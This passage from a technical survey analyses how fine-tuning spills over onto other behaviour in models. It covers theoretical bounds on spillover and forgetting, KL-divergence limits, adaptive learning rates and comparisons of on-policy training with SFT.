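The formula is easier to interpret when the inputs have a known distribution. Awasthi and colleagues take a linear model with one output and draw all the inputs from Gaussian distributions with mean zero. The covariance matrix is Σ1 for the fine-tuning inputs and Σ2 for the evaluation inputs. The trace of a covariance matrix, written Tr, is the sum of the variances of all the coordinates.

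If the inputs vary in many more directions than there are examples, the fine-tuning inputs are likely to be nearly perpendicular and of nearly equal length. Then, with high probability, σmax² is at most 1.5 · Tr(Σ1), and γ² is at least Tr(Σ1Σ2)/(3 · Tr(Σ1)). With α = 1, the bound becomes

Spill(θ̂; θ0) ≥ C · ‖r0‖² · Tr(Σ1Σ2) / Tr(Σ1)²

Tr(Σ1Σ2) is large when the two distributions vary in the same directions. Suppose the developer fine-tunes on 8 examples, each with a residual of size e, so ‖r0‖² = 8e². If each distribution has equal variance in every direction it uses, the bound is as follows.

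| Directions in which the inputs vary | Tr(Σ1Σ2)/Tr(Σ1)² | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| All 400 dimensions, for both distributions | 1/400 | 0.02Ce² |
| The same 50-dimensional subspace | 1/50 | 0.16Ce² |
| Two 50-dimensional subspaces sharing 25 directions | 1/100 | 0.08Ce² |
| Two 50-dimensional subspaces sharing none | 0 | 0 |

Extra dimensions reduce spillover because they make a random evaluation input nearly perpendicular to each of the eight fine-tuning inputs. They do little if the fine-tuning and evaluation inputs depend on the same small set of directions, even in a language model with billions of parameters.

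The linear proof gives C = 1/9. If the residuals don't depend on the inputs, standard results on Gaussian matrices also give the exact average spillover loss for the first two rows of the table. This average is about 0.010e² in 400 dimensions and 0.098e² in the 50-dimensional subspace, both roughly five times the bound. A typical evaluation output moves by about 0.14e in 400 dimensions and 0.44e in the subspace.

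The result requires m to be less than a small constant times each of two effective dimensions, that of Σ1 and that of a matrix describing the variation common to both distributions. The effective dimension of a matrix A is Tr(A)²/Tr(A²), which equals the number of directions if they all have the same variance. In the third row of the table, the two effective dimensions are 50 and 25. The constant is unspecified, so it isn't clear whether 8 examples are few enough. The same calculation extends to models that are linear in polynomial features of the input, with the covariances of those features in place of Σ1 and Σ2.

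### The subspace experiments

Awasthi and colleagues tested the theory on small models with artificial data. Each input was a sequence of five tokens, and each token was a vector of 80 numbers. The tokens of population A lay close to a random six-dimensional subspace and those of population B close to another, with a little noise added in every direction. The researchers varied how much the two subspaces overlapped, from sharing no directions to sharing all of them.

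A randomly generated "teacher" network supplied the correct labels. The researchers trained each model on 5,000 examples from both populations for 80 steps. They then changed the labels of a few examples from A, fine-tuned the model on these for 50 steps, and measured how much its outputs changed on 1,000 new examples from B. The table shows averages over 40 trials, each with 32 fine-tuning examples. The second model is a single attention layer, the component that lets a language model combine information from different tokens, followed by a small feed-forward network.

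| Model | Spillover with no shared directions | Spillover with identical subspaces |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.0026 | 0.1555 |
| Attention and feed-forward | 0.0062 | 0.1493 |

Spillover rose about 60-fold in the linear model and 24-fold in the other. A two-layer network showed a similar trend, and spillover increased with overlap at sample sizes from 8 to 100. The paper defines spillover loss with a factor of ½ but leaves that factor out of the formula given with the experiments, so the reported values may be twice the spillover loss, though this would not change the ratios.

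When the subspaces are identical, A and B are the same distribution, so the last column measures how far the edit generalised to new inputs of the kind the model had trained on. The label change was 4 · tanh(2z), where z is the average first coordinate of the five tokens. Its mean square is about 0.16, given how the researchers generated the inputs. If the published figures omit the ½, the outputs on new inputs changed by about as much as the edit required on its own examples. The similarity may be partly coincidental, because the models also had earlier errors that training could correct. A developer who wanted the model to learn the new rule might have welcomed this much spillover.

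The experiment is also good evidence against the idea that closeness to the fine-tuning data determines spillover. The average squared distance between an input from A and one from B is the same at every level of overlap, because both populations have mean zero and the same total variance, yet spillover rose sharply. However, the distance to the nearest fine-tuning example may have changed, so the experiment doesn't rule out every explanation based on distance.

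Thirty-two examples are too many to satisfy the Gaussian condition, which requires m to be a small fraction of the inputs' effective dimension. Each input has five tokens, which each vary mainly in six directions, so this dimension is about 30. The second effective dimension is even smaller, because only half the directions are shared.

In the linear model, the fine-tuning tangent space has 32 dimensions, but the main variation in B covers only 30. At least two directions in the tangent space are therefore perpendicular to that variation, and moving along them changes the outputs on B only through the added noise. So γ² equals the noise variance, no matter how many directions A and B share.

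Awasthi and colleagues report that the overlap they measured rose with the number of shared directions at m = 32. This is hard to reconcile with their description of the data, at least for the linear model. They note that the smallest eigenvalue can be tiny when the average overlap is not, and that it varies a lot between trials. They also computed a broader measure of how much of the kernel lies in the tangent space, which would rise with the number of shared directions. The experiments at m = 8 and m = 16 don't have this problem, and spillover there also rose with the measured overlap, so they support the theorem better than the main results do.

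The training method also differed from the theorem's. The researchers fine-tuned with Adam, whose steps can leave the tangent space even in a linear model. For example, if a linear model trains on one input whose many coordinates are independent Gaussians, the first Adam step changes every parameter by about the same amount, and about 36% of the step's squared length lies outside the tangent space. Awasthi and colleagues expect the argument to extend to other algorithms for which the proof's intermediate results hold, but they don't show that these results hold for Adam.

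### Scaling the inputs

A second set of experiments was meant to separate overlap from distance. Populations A and B had the same mean, but B's variance was up to 80 times A's according to the main text, or 64 times according to the appendix. As B's variance grew, the average squared distance between a token from A and one from B rose from 2 to 81, or to 65 using the appendix's figure. Spillover on B increased with this distance.

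The result shows that inputs far from the fine-tuning data can still suffer spillover loss. But it doesn't separate the effect of distance from that of overlap, because scaling the inputs increases both. In a linear model, multiplying the variance of the evaluation inputs by 80 also multiplies K_eval, γ² and the spillover loss by 80. The model's original outputs on B grow too, so fine-tuning doesn't change them by a larger proportion.

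A cleaner test would move the evaluation inputs away in a direction the edit doesn't use. In the firm's model, correcting the box charge doesn't change the price of a job with no boxes and 100 flights of stairs, even though that job is very far from job A. The same correction raises the price of a job with 100 boxes and no stairs by 100, although that job is just as far from job A on average measures like these.

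### A penalty on movement, and training on both populations

The researchers also penalized the parameters' squared distance from θ0 when fine-tuning the attention model on 100 examples. With the penalty, the parameters moved much less, but spillover remained large when the overlap was large.

A penalty also weakens the edit. Suppose the firm adds a penalty of half the squared distance from θ0 when it corrects job A. The price of job A then rises by 0.5 instead of 1, and the spillover loss falls from 0.25 to 0.0625. The spillover loss and the squared price change are both a quarter of what they were without the penalty. With one fine-tuning example in a linear model, a stronger penalty always reduces both by the same factor. With several examples, a penalty can also change the direction in which the parameters move, so a fair test has to compare penalised and unpenalised training at an equal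 fit to the new labels.

Awasthi and colleagues also fine-tuned the attention model on examples from both populations, with the edited labels on each, and found a small error. They wanted to rule out that B was too hard for the model to learn. That difficulty would matter if they were measuring errors on B, but spillover loss doesn't use labels. The check also doesn't show whether the model could have learned the new labels on A while keeping its old outputs on B. Training on edited examples from A together with unedited ones from B would test that.

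### Applying the bound to language models

The bound is most useful for very small fine-tuning sets, because adding an example enlarges the tangent space and so never increases γ. Suppose the firm fine-tunes on jobs A and B, each with a target price of 3, and again measures spillover on an even mixture of jobs like B and C. Compared with training on A alone, γ² falls from 0.5 to 0.19, σmax² rises from 1 to 2.62, and the linear bound falls from 0.25 to 0.04. The actual spillover loss is still 0.25, because job B's price now stays the same and job C's falls by 1.

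A small test set can make the bound useless. The rank of K_eval is at most the total number of outputs across the evaluation inputs. If the evaluation distribution consists of 200 questions and the fine-tuning set has 201 examples, with the same number of outputs per question and per example, some direction in the tangent space has no first-order effect on any of the questions. Then γ is zero, even if the actual edit affects all of them.

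Language models pose a further problem because their outputs are very large. Eight answers of ten tokens each, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, give a tangent space of up to eight million dimensions. The smallest effect among so many directions is likely to be tiny, even if the effect in the direction training takes is large. A developer who can compute γ for a model in the lazy regime can usually also estimate that direction and forecast its effect. For a planned run, this forecast will be more informative than the bound, which is better suited to explaining why spillover happens at all.

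The theorem also requires squared loss and parameters that converge to values fitting the edit exactly. With the usual loss for language models, such values may not exist. *Deep learning theory lecture notes* proves this for a broad class of networks trained with a related loss, the exponential loss. Once the model classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its parameters keeps reducing the loss, which approaches zero without reaching it. In practice, developers stop training early. The linear argument still applies to whatever change training has produced by then, but the proof for networks would need a different convergence result.

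A low overlap does not show that spillover will be small. When γ is zero, the theorem guarantees only that spillover is at least zero. The proof subtracts a network's drift out of the original tangent space as an error term, but that drift can itself change the evaluation outputs.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, analyse a related kind of drift. They consider the parameter directions that most affect a model's answers to safety prompts, and suppose that the fine-tuning gradient starts out almost perpendicular to them. As the parameters move, the gradient changes direction, and it may turn towards the sensitive ones. Let ε be the limit on the initial overlap and κ the strength of this turning. After a short training time t, the movement in the sensitive directions, weighted by how much each one matters, is at least

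½κt² − εt − (terms of order t³)

With ε = 0.01 and κ = 0.1, and ignoring the last terms, the lower bound on movement becomes positive after t = 0.2. The change in the model's answers grows with the square of the movement. Once the first term dominates, doubling the training time quadruples the guaranteed movement and makes the guaranteed change in answers 16 times as large. The result holds only for an initial period and only if κ is above zero. Springer and colleagues didn't measure κ in a language model because the calculation requires too much computation.

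They did test a simpler overlap score on a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 3 billion. The score multiplies each change in the weights by an estimate of how much it affects safe answers. They fine-tuned both models on seven datasets and had another language model rate the harmfulness of the fine-tuned models' answers to 520 dangerous requests.

When Springer and colleagues trained all the weights, the score was high for openly harmful data and for bad medical and financial advice, and lower for ordinary tasks such as summarising conversations. It didn't clearly identify a set of 100 harmless-looking instructions that also made the models more harmful. With LoRA, the score had no clear relationship to harmfulness. They present the score as a way to assess risk before deployment, but calculating it requires the weight changes from the finished run, so a developer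 has to fine-tune the model first.

Awasthi and colleagues suggest that tangent-space overlap might explain emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model misbehave broadly. They say that this needs a more detailed study of real language models. Such a study would have to measure the overlap before training and check whether it predicts the change in outputs better than simpler measures, such as the gradient inner product.

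## Upper bounds and KL divergence

A lower bound can show that an edit will have side effects, but a developer about to release a fine-tuned model usually wants an upper bound on how large those effects can be. The upper bounds in earlier sections required a nearly linear model or measurements from a reference run. KL divergence provides an upper bound that holds for any two models, regardless of how training turned one into the other.

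### From KL divergence to a change in score

Take one prompt, and give every possible answer y a score f(y) between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If p0 and p̂ are the base and fine-tuned models' distributions over whole answers, fine-tuning changes the expected score by

Σ f(y) · (p̂(y) − p0(y))

This sum is largest when f is 1 for every answer that became more likely and 0 for the rest. It then equals the total probability those answers gained, which is the *total variation distance* between the two distributions. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, says that this distance is at most √(KL/2). Therefore

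|change in expected score| ≤ √( KL(p̂ ‖ p0) / 2 )

The average of the right-hand side over prompts from the evaluation distribution limits the change in the average score.

Khan and colleagues prove this result with √(2·KL), which is twice as large, because their proof adds up all the changes in probability, both increases and decreases. But probabilities sum to 1, so the increases equal the decreases, and a score between 0 and 1 can change by at most half that total.

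| KL divergence, in nats | Largest change in score | With Khan and colleagues' constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 1 point | 2 points |
| 0.02 | 10 points | 20 points |
| 0.5 | 50 points | 100 points |
| 2 or more | 100 points | 100 points |

At 2 nats the bound allows a change of 100 points, which is the most any two models can differ by, so it guarantees nothing. Other inequalities are slightly tighter there, but not enough to help. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, for example, still allows a change of 93 points.

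Total variation distance is the same in both directions, so the bound also holds with KL(base‖fine-tuned), and a developer can use whichever divergence is smaller. The bound limits gains as well as drops. For example, raising a model's score on a new task from 50% to 90% requires a KL divergence of at least 0.32 nats on that task's prompts.

Pinsker's inequality gives loose bounds on rare behaviour. Suppose the base model gives harmful answers to 0.1% of prompts and KL(fine-tuned‖base) is 0.02. The inequality allows the rate to rise to 10.1%. But sorting answers into harmful and harmless can't increase the KL divergence, so the KL between the two models' rates of harmful answers must also be at most 0.02. That limits the new rate to about 1.2%.

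### Why long answers make the bound empty

The KL divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. Changing an even choice between two words to 57–43 gives a divergence of about 0.01 nats. If every token in a 200-token answer shifts that much, the total is 2 nats and the bound no longer rules out any change. The bound guarantees a change of at most 10 points only if the average divergence is at most 0.0001 nats per token, or 0.000002 for a chain of reasoning 10,000 tokens long.

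The bound is this weak because it has to cover every possible score, including one that rewards phrases the fine-tuned model uses more often. Hundreds of small changes in wording can make the two models' texts easy to tell apart, even if both models are equally accurate.

A developer can get a tighter bound by computing the KL divergence only for the part of the answer that affects the score. This is easy on a multiple-choice test where the model replies with one letter, because there are few possible replies. For a maths problem with a long solution, finding the probability of each final answer usually means sampling many solutions and checking their final answers. By then the developer has measured the change in the score directly and no longer needs the bound.

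### A bound on each training step

A different bound applies to the loss and follows training step by step. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, prove that one step of stochastic gradient descent with learning rate η satisfies

rise in evaluation loss ≤ C1 · η · √L_B + C2 · η² · L_B

where L_B is the loss on the current training batch. For small steps the first term dominates. With the same learning rate, a batch with a loss of 4 therefore has four times the allowance of a batch with a loss of 0.25.

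The proof starts by showing that the evaluation loss can't rise by more than the largest change in any answer's log-probability. A Taylor expansion limits that change to a multiple of the step's length, plus a curvature term. The step is η times the gradient, and for each token the gradient is the Jacobian of the raw scores multiplied by the gap between the predicted and target probabilities. By Pinsker's inequality, the size of that gap is at most √(2·KL(target‖model)), and this KL divergence is never larger than the loss.

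The theorem assumes that the inputs and parameters stay within fixed limits and that the network's activation functions have bounded first and second derivatives. These assumptions guarantee finite maximums for the sensitivity M of the raw scores to the parameters, the gradient G of any log-probability, and its curvature H. The proof gives C1 = √2·G·M and C2 = H·M². These are worst cases over every input and parameter setting within those limits, so they could be enormous in a large model. Prashant and colleagues don't estimate them.

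The bound also does not depend on how the new task relates to the evaluation distribution. In the removal firm's model, correcting the price of job A has no effect on job C, but a worst-case bound would allow both B and C to change. The square root also describes the gradient inaccurately once the model has nearly learned its targets. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.99, the loss is about 0.01 and the proof allows a gap of 0.14, but the real gap is at most 0.014.

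Adding up the bounds for each step gives a bound for the whole run. Suppose the learning rate is constant at 0.00001 and the batch loss starts at 4 and falls by 1% per step. The leading terms then add up to at most 0.004·C1, however long the run lasts, because they shrink geometrically.

Prashant and colleagues instead propose a learning rate that rises as the loss falls:

η = κ / √L_B

This keeps the leading term at C1·κ on every step, so the total after T steps is C1·κ·T. If the first step is the same size as in the example above, κ is 0.00002. The total then reaches 0.004·C1 after 200 steps and 0.02·C1 after 1,000, which is five times the limit for the constant rate. The adaptive run may need fewer steps, but the bound alone is no reason to prefer it. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't intend their analysis to identify the best schedule or show that the bound is tight.

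The summed bound can also grow too large to be informative. The theorem assumes bounded raw scores, so no probability can fall below some minimum and no loss can exceed a fixed maximum. Once the summed bound passes that maximum, it adds nothing to what the assumptions already imply.

### How well the adaptive learning rate works

The practical version of this schedule, called FINCH, uses a moving average of the batch loss and caps the learning rate at 0.00005. Prashant and colleagues tested it by training models on chemistry questions, instructions in Galician, and facts about 200 fictional authors. The table shows the results for the fictional authors. The last column averages the changes on MMLU, IFEval and two commonsense tests.

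| Model | Training | Accuracy on new facts | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 4 billion parameters | None | 53.5% | 0 |
| Qwen | Ordinary SFT | 83.5% | −9.6 points |
| Qwen | SFT, small learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 points |
| Qwen | FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 points |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | None | 52.8% | 0 |
| Llama | Ordinary SFT | 83.3% | −9.0 points |
| Llama | SFT, small learning rate | 69.5% | −1.4 points |
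| Llama | FINCH | 84.3% | −1.2 points |

These comparisons are informative because FINCH matched ordinary SFT on the new task. The researchers set the small learning rate to the largest value that kept average forgetting below 2 points on validation data. Both models learned much more with FINCH than with this small rate, and forgot about as little. However, the researchers trained the baselines for at most five passes through the data, and a small rate might have caught up in a longer run.

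The paper reports that FINCH reduces forgetting by 93%. This figure compares the sums of the average net changes over the two models and three tasks, which are −61.9 points for ordinary SFT and −3.9 for FINCH. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the Qwen model trained on the fictional authors lost 2.6 points with FINCH and 13.9 with ordinary SFT. FINCH also made the model's stated confidence a worse guide to whether it was right, though less so than ordinary SFT did.

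The theorem may not explain these results, because the experiments used AdamW, a variant of Adam. Adam rescales its steps, so a batch with a high loss doesn't lead to a proportionally larger step. That removes much of the reason for dividing the learning rate by √L_B. The schedule may help simply because the learning rate starts low and rises later. A comparison with a learning rate that rises at the same pace but ignores the loss could test this.

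### The classical bound for a change of distribution

Neither of these bounds uses the similarity between the fine-tuning data and the evaluation data. An older result does. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, bound a classifier's error on one distribution, E, by its error on another, D:

error on E ≤ error on D + ½ · d(D, E) + λ

Two classifiers that the learner can produce may disagree at different rates on D and E. The term d is twice the largest difference between these rates for any pair. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of errors on D and E that a single such classifier can achieve. If the error on D is 2%, half of d is 10% and λ is 3%, the error on E is at most 15%.

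The base model doesn't appear in this formula, so the bound can't show how much of the error fine-tuning caused.

One can bring in the base model by using its answers as the labels. The "error" is then the share of answers that fine-tuning changed. The base model has no error by this standard, so λ is zero and

changed answers on E ≤ changed answers on D + ½ · d(D, E)

This bound limits spillover only if d is small. A large network can represent almost any pair of classifiers, including two that agree on every maths question and disagree on every French one. This puts half of d close to 1 for maths and French, so the bound rules out almost nothing there. In theory, a small change on the new task guarantees little about the change on a very different task.

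### KL divergence on the new task

Shenfeld and colleagues nevertheless found that the change on the new task, measured by KL(base‖fine-tuned), can be a good predictor of forgetting elsewhere.

Their most controlled experiment used a small image classifier and a task they call ParityMNIST. The network sees a handwritten digit and has to name any digit of the same parity, so a picture of a 4 has five correct answers. They pre-trained the network on 500 pictures of digits and 500 of clothing, then fine-tuned it only on the digits and measured how much it forgot about the clothing.

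The experiment compared several ways of teaching a network to label a digit with another of the same parity, or with the digit itself. One SFT run labelled every even digit "0" and every odd digit "1". Another chose labels at random, between "0" and "4" for even digits and between "1" and "5" for odd ones. In reinforcement learning, the network received a reward for any answer of the right parity. Each method had about 500 results, including checkpoints from the middle of training.

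The two kinds of SFT led to different trade-offs between learning and forgetting. But when the researchers plotted forgetting against the KL divergence KL(base‖fine-tuned), the results for SFT and reinforcement learning fell on one curve. A quadratic curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 93% for KL in the other direction, 80% for total variation distance, and 34% to 58% for measures of how far the weights had moved. In language models, a quadratic curve in KL(base‖fine-tuned) accounted for 71%.

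Training time alone seems unlikely to explain the correlation between forgetting and KL divergence. Longer training tends to increase both, which would produce some correlation, but it also moves the weights further, and that distance predicted forgetting much less well than KL divergence did. Training time alone also doesn't easily explain why methods with different trade-offs would follow the same curve.

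To test whether a smaller KL divergence would reduce forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues built a set of "oracle" labels. For each picture, they took the base model's probabilities, set those for digits of the wrong parity to zero and scaled up the rest to sum to 1. If the base model gives a picture of an 8 probabilities of 0.3 for "4", 0.2 for "8" and 0.5 for "9", the oracle labels it "4" 60% of the time and "8" 40% of the time. These labels have the smallest KL(labels‖base) of any that make every answer correct. The paper's formula uses KL in the other direction, which is infinite if the base model gives a wrong digit any probability, but the labels are constructed the same way.

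SFT on the oracle labels forgot less than reinforcement learning. SFT on labels from a network trained with reinforcement learning forgot about as much as reinforcement learning did. The choice of labels therefore mattered more than the training algorithm in this experiment.

### On-policy and off-policy training

The same researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. For SFT, the answers came from another source, such as correct solutions from DeepSeek R1 in maths. Training on such answers is *off-policy*, while reinforcement learning is *on-policy* because the model learns from new answers it generates throughout training.

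Reinforcement learning improved the new skills with almost no loss on six other benchmarks, while SFT's losses grew as it learned more. Reinforcement learning also changed the models' internal states for unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs less than SFT did. On a scale where 1 means the paragraphs have the same relationships to each other as in the base model, reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and SFT scored 0.56. In a separate comparison of Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, larger models didn't have a better trade-off between learning and forgetting under SFT.

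Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning also penalises wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task to separate the effects of the two differences.

| Method | Source of the answers | Learns from wrong answers | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning | The model itself | Yes | Low |
| Training only on the model's correct answers | The model itself | No | Low |
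| SimPO | Other models | Yes | High |
| SFT | Other models | No | High |

Forgetting depended on where the answers came from, not on the penalty for wrong answers. The two on-policy methods also reached the same accuracy with a smaller KL divergence from the base model.

A possible reason is that when a model samples answers to a prompt and keeps only the correct ones, those answers follow its own distribution restricted to correct answers. This is the oracle recipe. If the base model is right with probability s, a model that matches this distribution has a KL(fine-tuned‖base) of −ln s, the smallest possible for a model that is always right. This is 0.69 nats if the base model is right half the time and 4.6 nats if it is right 1% of the time. Even on-policy training must therefore change a model a great deal to teach it something it almost never does.

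Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeating this process converges to the model with the smallest KL(fine-tuned‖base) among those that are always correct. The proof assumes a reward of 0 or 1 and a family of models with a simple geometric structure that neural networks generally lack. In practice, reinforcement learning caused more forgetting than SFT on the oracle labels, so it doesn't seem to have found the best solution.

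*Retaining by Doing* adds evidence for the advantage of on-policy training. It compares GRPO with SFT on answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using three new tasks: IFEval, MMLU and Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle with a target number. It measures the change outside the trained task as an average over the other tasks, harder maths problems and two safety tests.

| Model | New task | SFT: gain | SFT: change elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: change elsewhere |
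|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | IFEval | 25.2 | −27.8 | 18.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama, 8 billion | MMLU | 11.1 | −38.5 | 14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama, 8 billion | Countdown | 25.5 | −36.4 | 60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | IFEval | 24.2 | −5.6 | 17.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | MMLU | 9.4 | −14.6 | 8.4 | −0.2 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | Countdown | 10.4 | −29.2 | 29.2 | +0.3 |

On MMLU and Countdown, models trained with GRPO forgot far less while learning about as much or more. On IFEval they learned less, which may partly explain why they forgot less there. Removing GRPO's penalty on KL divergence from the base model made little difference, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. Models trained with REINFORCE, an older and simpler form of reinforcement learning, also forgot little, although they usually learned less than those trained with GRPO.

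The default learning rate in these SFT experiments was 0.0001, which may exaggerate the difference. In SFT on the base model's own answers, a rate of 0.00001 reduced forgetting but gave a smaller gain, even with more passes. But Cho and colleagues found on another task that lowering the rate much further could prevent most forgetting without reducing the gain. Shenfeld and colleagues made the comparison fairer by using the best results from many settings, but their lowest rate was also 0.00001.

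A simulation in *Retaining by Doing* shows that on-policy training doesn't always cause less forgetting than SFT. It represents old knowledge and the new task as two peaks in a probability distribution. A model that can form only one peak has to move it away from the old knowledge to learn the new task. In that case, the on-policy objective lost slightly more of the old peak than the SFT objective, 0.70 against 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the model started with two peaks, the on-policy objective moved the spare one to the new task and left the old one almost unchanged, while the SFT objective lost 0.12 of the old peak.

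### Why the base model's own answers may not be enough

*Retaining by Doing* sampled answers from base language models once, kept the correct ones and used them for SFT. The models still forgot a lot, although the oracle experiment suggests that the base model's own correct answers should be excellent training data. Khan and colleagues got a similar result when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on one answer per prompt from the base model. Its score on a science test fell from 80.5% to 51.8%, compared with 42.7% after ordinary SFT and 80.2% after GRPO.

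One possible explanation is that a single answer is a very small sample from the base model's distribution. Repeated training on it raises the probability of that exact wording and lowers the probability of all the other correct answers. The digit classifier had only five correct labels for each picture, so a sample of labels represented the oracle distribution much better. With long texts, training can produce a model far from the ideal distribution even when the data comes from that distribution.

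Generating new answers during training should reduce this problem, because the model isn't trained repeatedly on the same few texts. *Retaining by Doing* found that generating them once per pass through the data was often enough. Qwen models trained this way matched or exceeded ordinary SFT on IFEval and MMLU, with little or no forgetting. This requires less computation than reinforcement learning, which generates answers at every step.

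### How far the KL law holds

Pinsker's inequality can't explain the law that Shenfeld and colleagues found, because the inequality requires the KL divergence on evaluation prompts, while the law uses the divergence on the new task. A change on the new task doesn't determine the change elsewhere, just as the removal firm can correct the price of job A with or without changing the price of job B. The law must therefore depend on some regularity in how training changes real networks, but Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know the mechanism.

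Later evidence is mixed. The relationship didn't always hold in the experiments in *Retaining by Doing*, and the context-distillation study mentioned earlier sometimes found the reverse.

Khan and colleagues find that forgetting rises with KL divergence, but their experiment is a weak test of the law. The SFT methods had both high KL and high forgetting, while GRPO and their own method, which trains on answers saved from earlier checkpoints, had little of either. A difference between two groups of methods can produce a strong trend even if KL and forgetting are unrelated within each group. The paper is also inconsistent about which prompts it used to measure KL. The main text refers to prompts from the new task, but the appendix refers to evaluation prompts. If the appendix is right, the result is closer to what we would expect from Pinsker's inequality and doesn't test the law at all.

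A developer can still use KL on the new task to compare checkpoints of one model during training, when running every evaluation would be impractical. They should first check on a few finished runs that it predicts forgetting for that model and task. A threshold from another model could be badly wrong, and a low value doesn't limit how much the model has changed on prompts outside the new task.

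## When changed outputs mean higher loss

A developer who has the right answers can measure whether changed outputs have become worse. To predict harm, they have to consider how much the fine-tuning inputs overlap with the evaluation inputs, and whether the same rule gives the right answers to both.

### Conflicting and shared labels

Suppose a linear model outputs θ·x on an input x. We train it on a single input u and measure its squared loss on another input w. Both inputs have length 1 and the angle between them is φ, so u·w = cos φ. The inputs are identical when φ is 0° and orthogonal when φ is 90°.

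Suppose fine-tuning has to change the output on u by r. Every gradient step is a multiple of u, so the parameters move by ru in total and the output on w changes by r cos φ. If the model was right about w before, and the right answer hasn't changed, then

added loss on w = r²cos²φ

The labels conflict in this way when the removal firm agrees a special price with one customer but should charge everyone else the same as before. The more another job resembles that customer's, the larger the error in its new price.

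Now suppose that one true function, with parameters θ*, gives the right answers to both inputs, and that the base model has already fitted w exactly. Its remaining error, θ* − θ0, must be perpendicular to w. In a model with two parameters there is only one such direction, v, so the error is av, where a is the part of the true function that w doesn't reveal. Since u = w cos φ + v sin φ, the model's output on u is wrong by a sin φ. That is the size of the edit, r, so

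loss on w after fitting u = (a sin φ)²cos²φ = a²sin²φ cos²φ

This equals (a²/4)·sin²(2φ), which is zero at 0° and 90° and reaches its maximum, a²/4, at 45°. At 0° the model has already learned the answer to u from w, so it has nothing to change, and at 90° the change doesn't affect w. With more parameters, a is the part of the error that lies in the plane of u and w.

This can happen even when the firm's data is correct. Suppose the true charges are 3 per box and nothing for stairs, but the base model charges 2 per box and 1 per flight. It prices job B, with one box and one flight, correctly at 3 because its two errors cancel. Correcting job A's price from 2 to 3 raises job B's price to 4, which is 1 too high.

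Overlap helps when the model hasn't learned w yet. If its errors are equally likely to point in any direction and the average squared loss on each input is 1, fitting u removes the error along u and leaves an average loss of sin²φ on w.

| Angle | Conflicting labels, r = 1 | Shared function, w already fitted, a = 1 | Shared function, random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| 30° | +0.75 | +0.19 | −0.75 |
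| 45° | +0.50 | +0.25 | −0.50 |
| 60° | +0.25 | +0.19 | −0.25 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A first-order estimate would miss every increase in the table, because the model has already fitted w.

With a shared function, fitting a correct answer never increases the length of the error θ* − θ, even when it makes some outputs worse. For the firm, correcting job A cut the squared length of this error from 2 to 1. If the evaluation distribution covers every direction equally, the average loss is proportional to that squared length, so fitting a correct answer can't increase it.

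### Forgetting in linear regression

*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) extends the shared-function case from single inputs to sequences of tasks. Each task leaves some of the model's parameters undetermined, and a single parameter vector θ* of length at most 1 fits all the tasks. The model starts at zero and trains on one task at a time until it fits that task exactly. Forgetting is the average squared loss on the tasks seen so far, scaled so that it can't exceed 1.

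For two tasks, they prove that training on the second causes no forgetting, whatever θ* is, exactly when every principal angle between the tasks is 0° or 90°. Principal angles extend the angle between two inputs to the spaces spanned by two sets of inputs. With one input per task, the worst-case forgetting is ½sin²φ cos²φ, which is the formula above with a = 1, averaged over both tasks. The result agrees with experiments by Ramasesh and colleagues, in which neural networks forgot little when two tasks were very similar or very different.

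Doan and colleagues concluded that more similar tasks carry a greater risk of forgetting. Evron and colleagues attribute their disagreement with this conclusion to a loose upper bound in the earlier work. The two views are compatible if we specify how the tasks' labels are related. For an edit of fixed size, more overlap between tasks means more forgetting. But when the same function fits both tasks' labels, more overlap also makes the edit smaller.

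Retraining on the earlier task changes which angles are worst. The next table gives the loss on w, with a = 1, after the model has trained on w and then u, either once or in repeated cycles.

| Angle | One cycle | Two cycles | Ten cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.029 | 0.028 | 0.017 |
| 45° | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.000001 |
| 80° | 0.029 | 0.00003 | Almost 0 |

Nearly identical tasks cause little forgetting at first, but each pass also corrects little of the remaining error, so the forgetting persists.

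A long series of small edits can do much more damage than a single large one. Suppose a model has fitted one input and then trains on 90 more, each rotated by another 1°. Fitting each new input removes a tiny part of the error and turns the rest slightly. By the end, the error has turned 90° and points along the original input, and the squared loss on that input is 0.97 of its maximum. Training directly on the last input, which is perpendicular to the original, would have caused no forgetting. Evron and colleagues use a similar construction to show that forgetting can come arbitrarily close to 1, even though one function fits every task.

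The order of the tasks therefore matters a lot. In the main bounds, k is the number of tasks the model has trained on (including repeats), T is the number of different tasks, d is the number of parameters, and e is about 2.718. The rank of a task is its number of independent inputs.

| Order | Worst-case forgetting |
|---|---|
| Each task once, in a fixed order | Approaches 1 as k grows |
| Two tasks in alternation | About 1/(2e(k − 1)) |
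| Three or more tasks, in a repeated cycle | At least T²/(24ek), and at most the smaller of T²/√k and T²(d − largest rank)/(2k) |
| Tasks drawn at random | At most 9(d − average rank)/k, on average |

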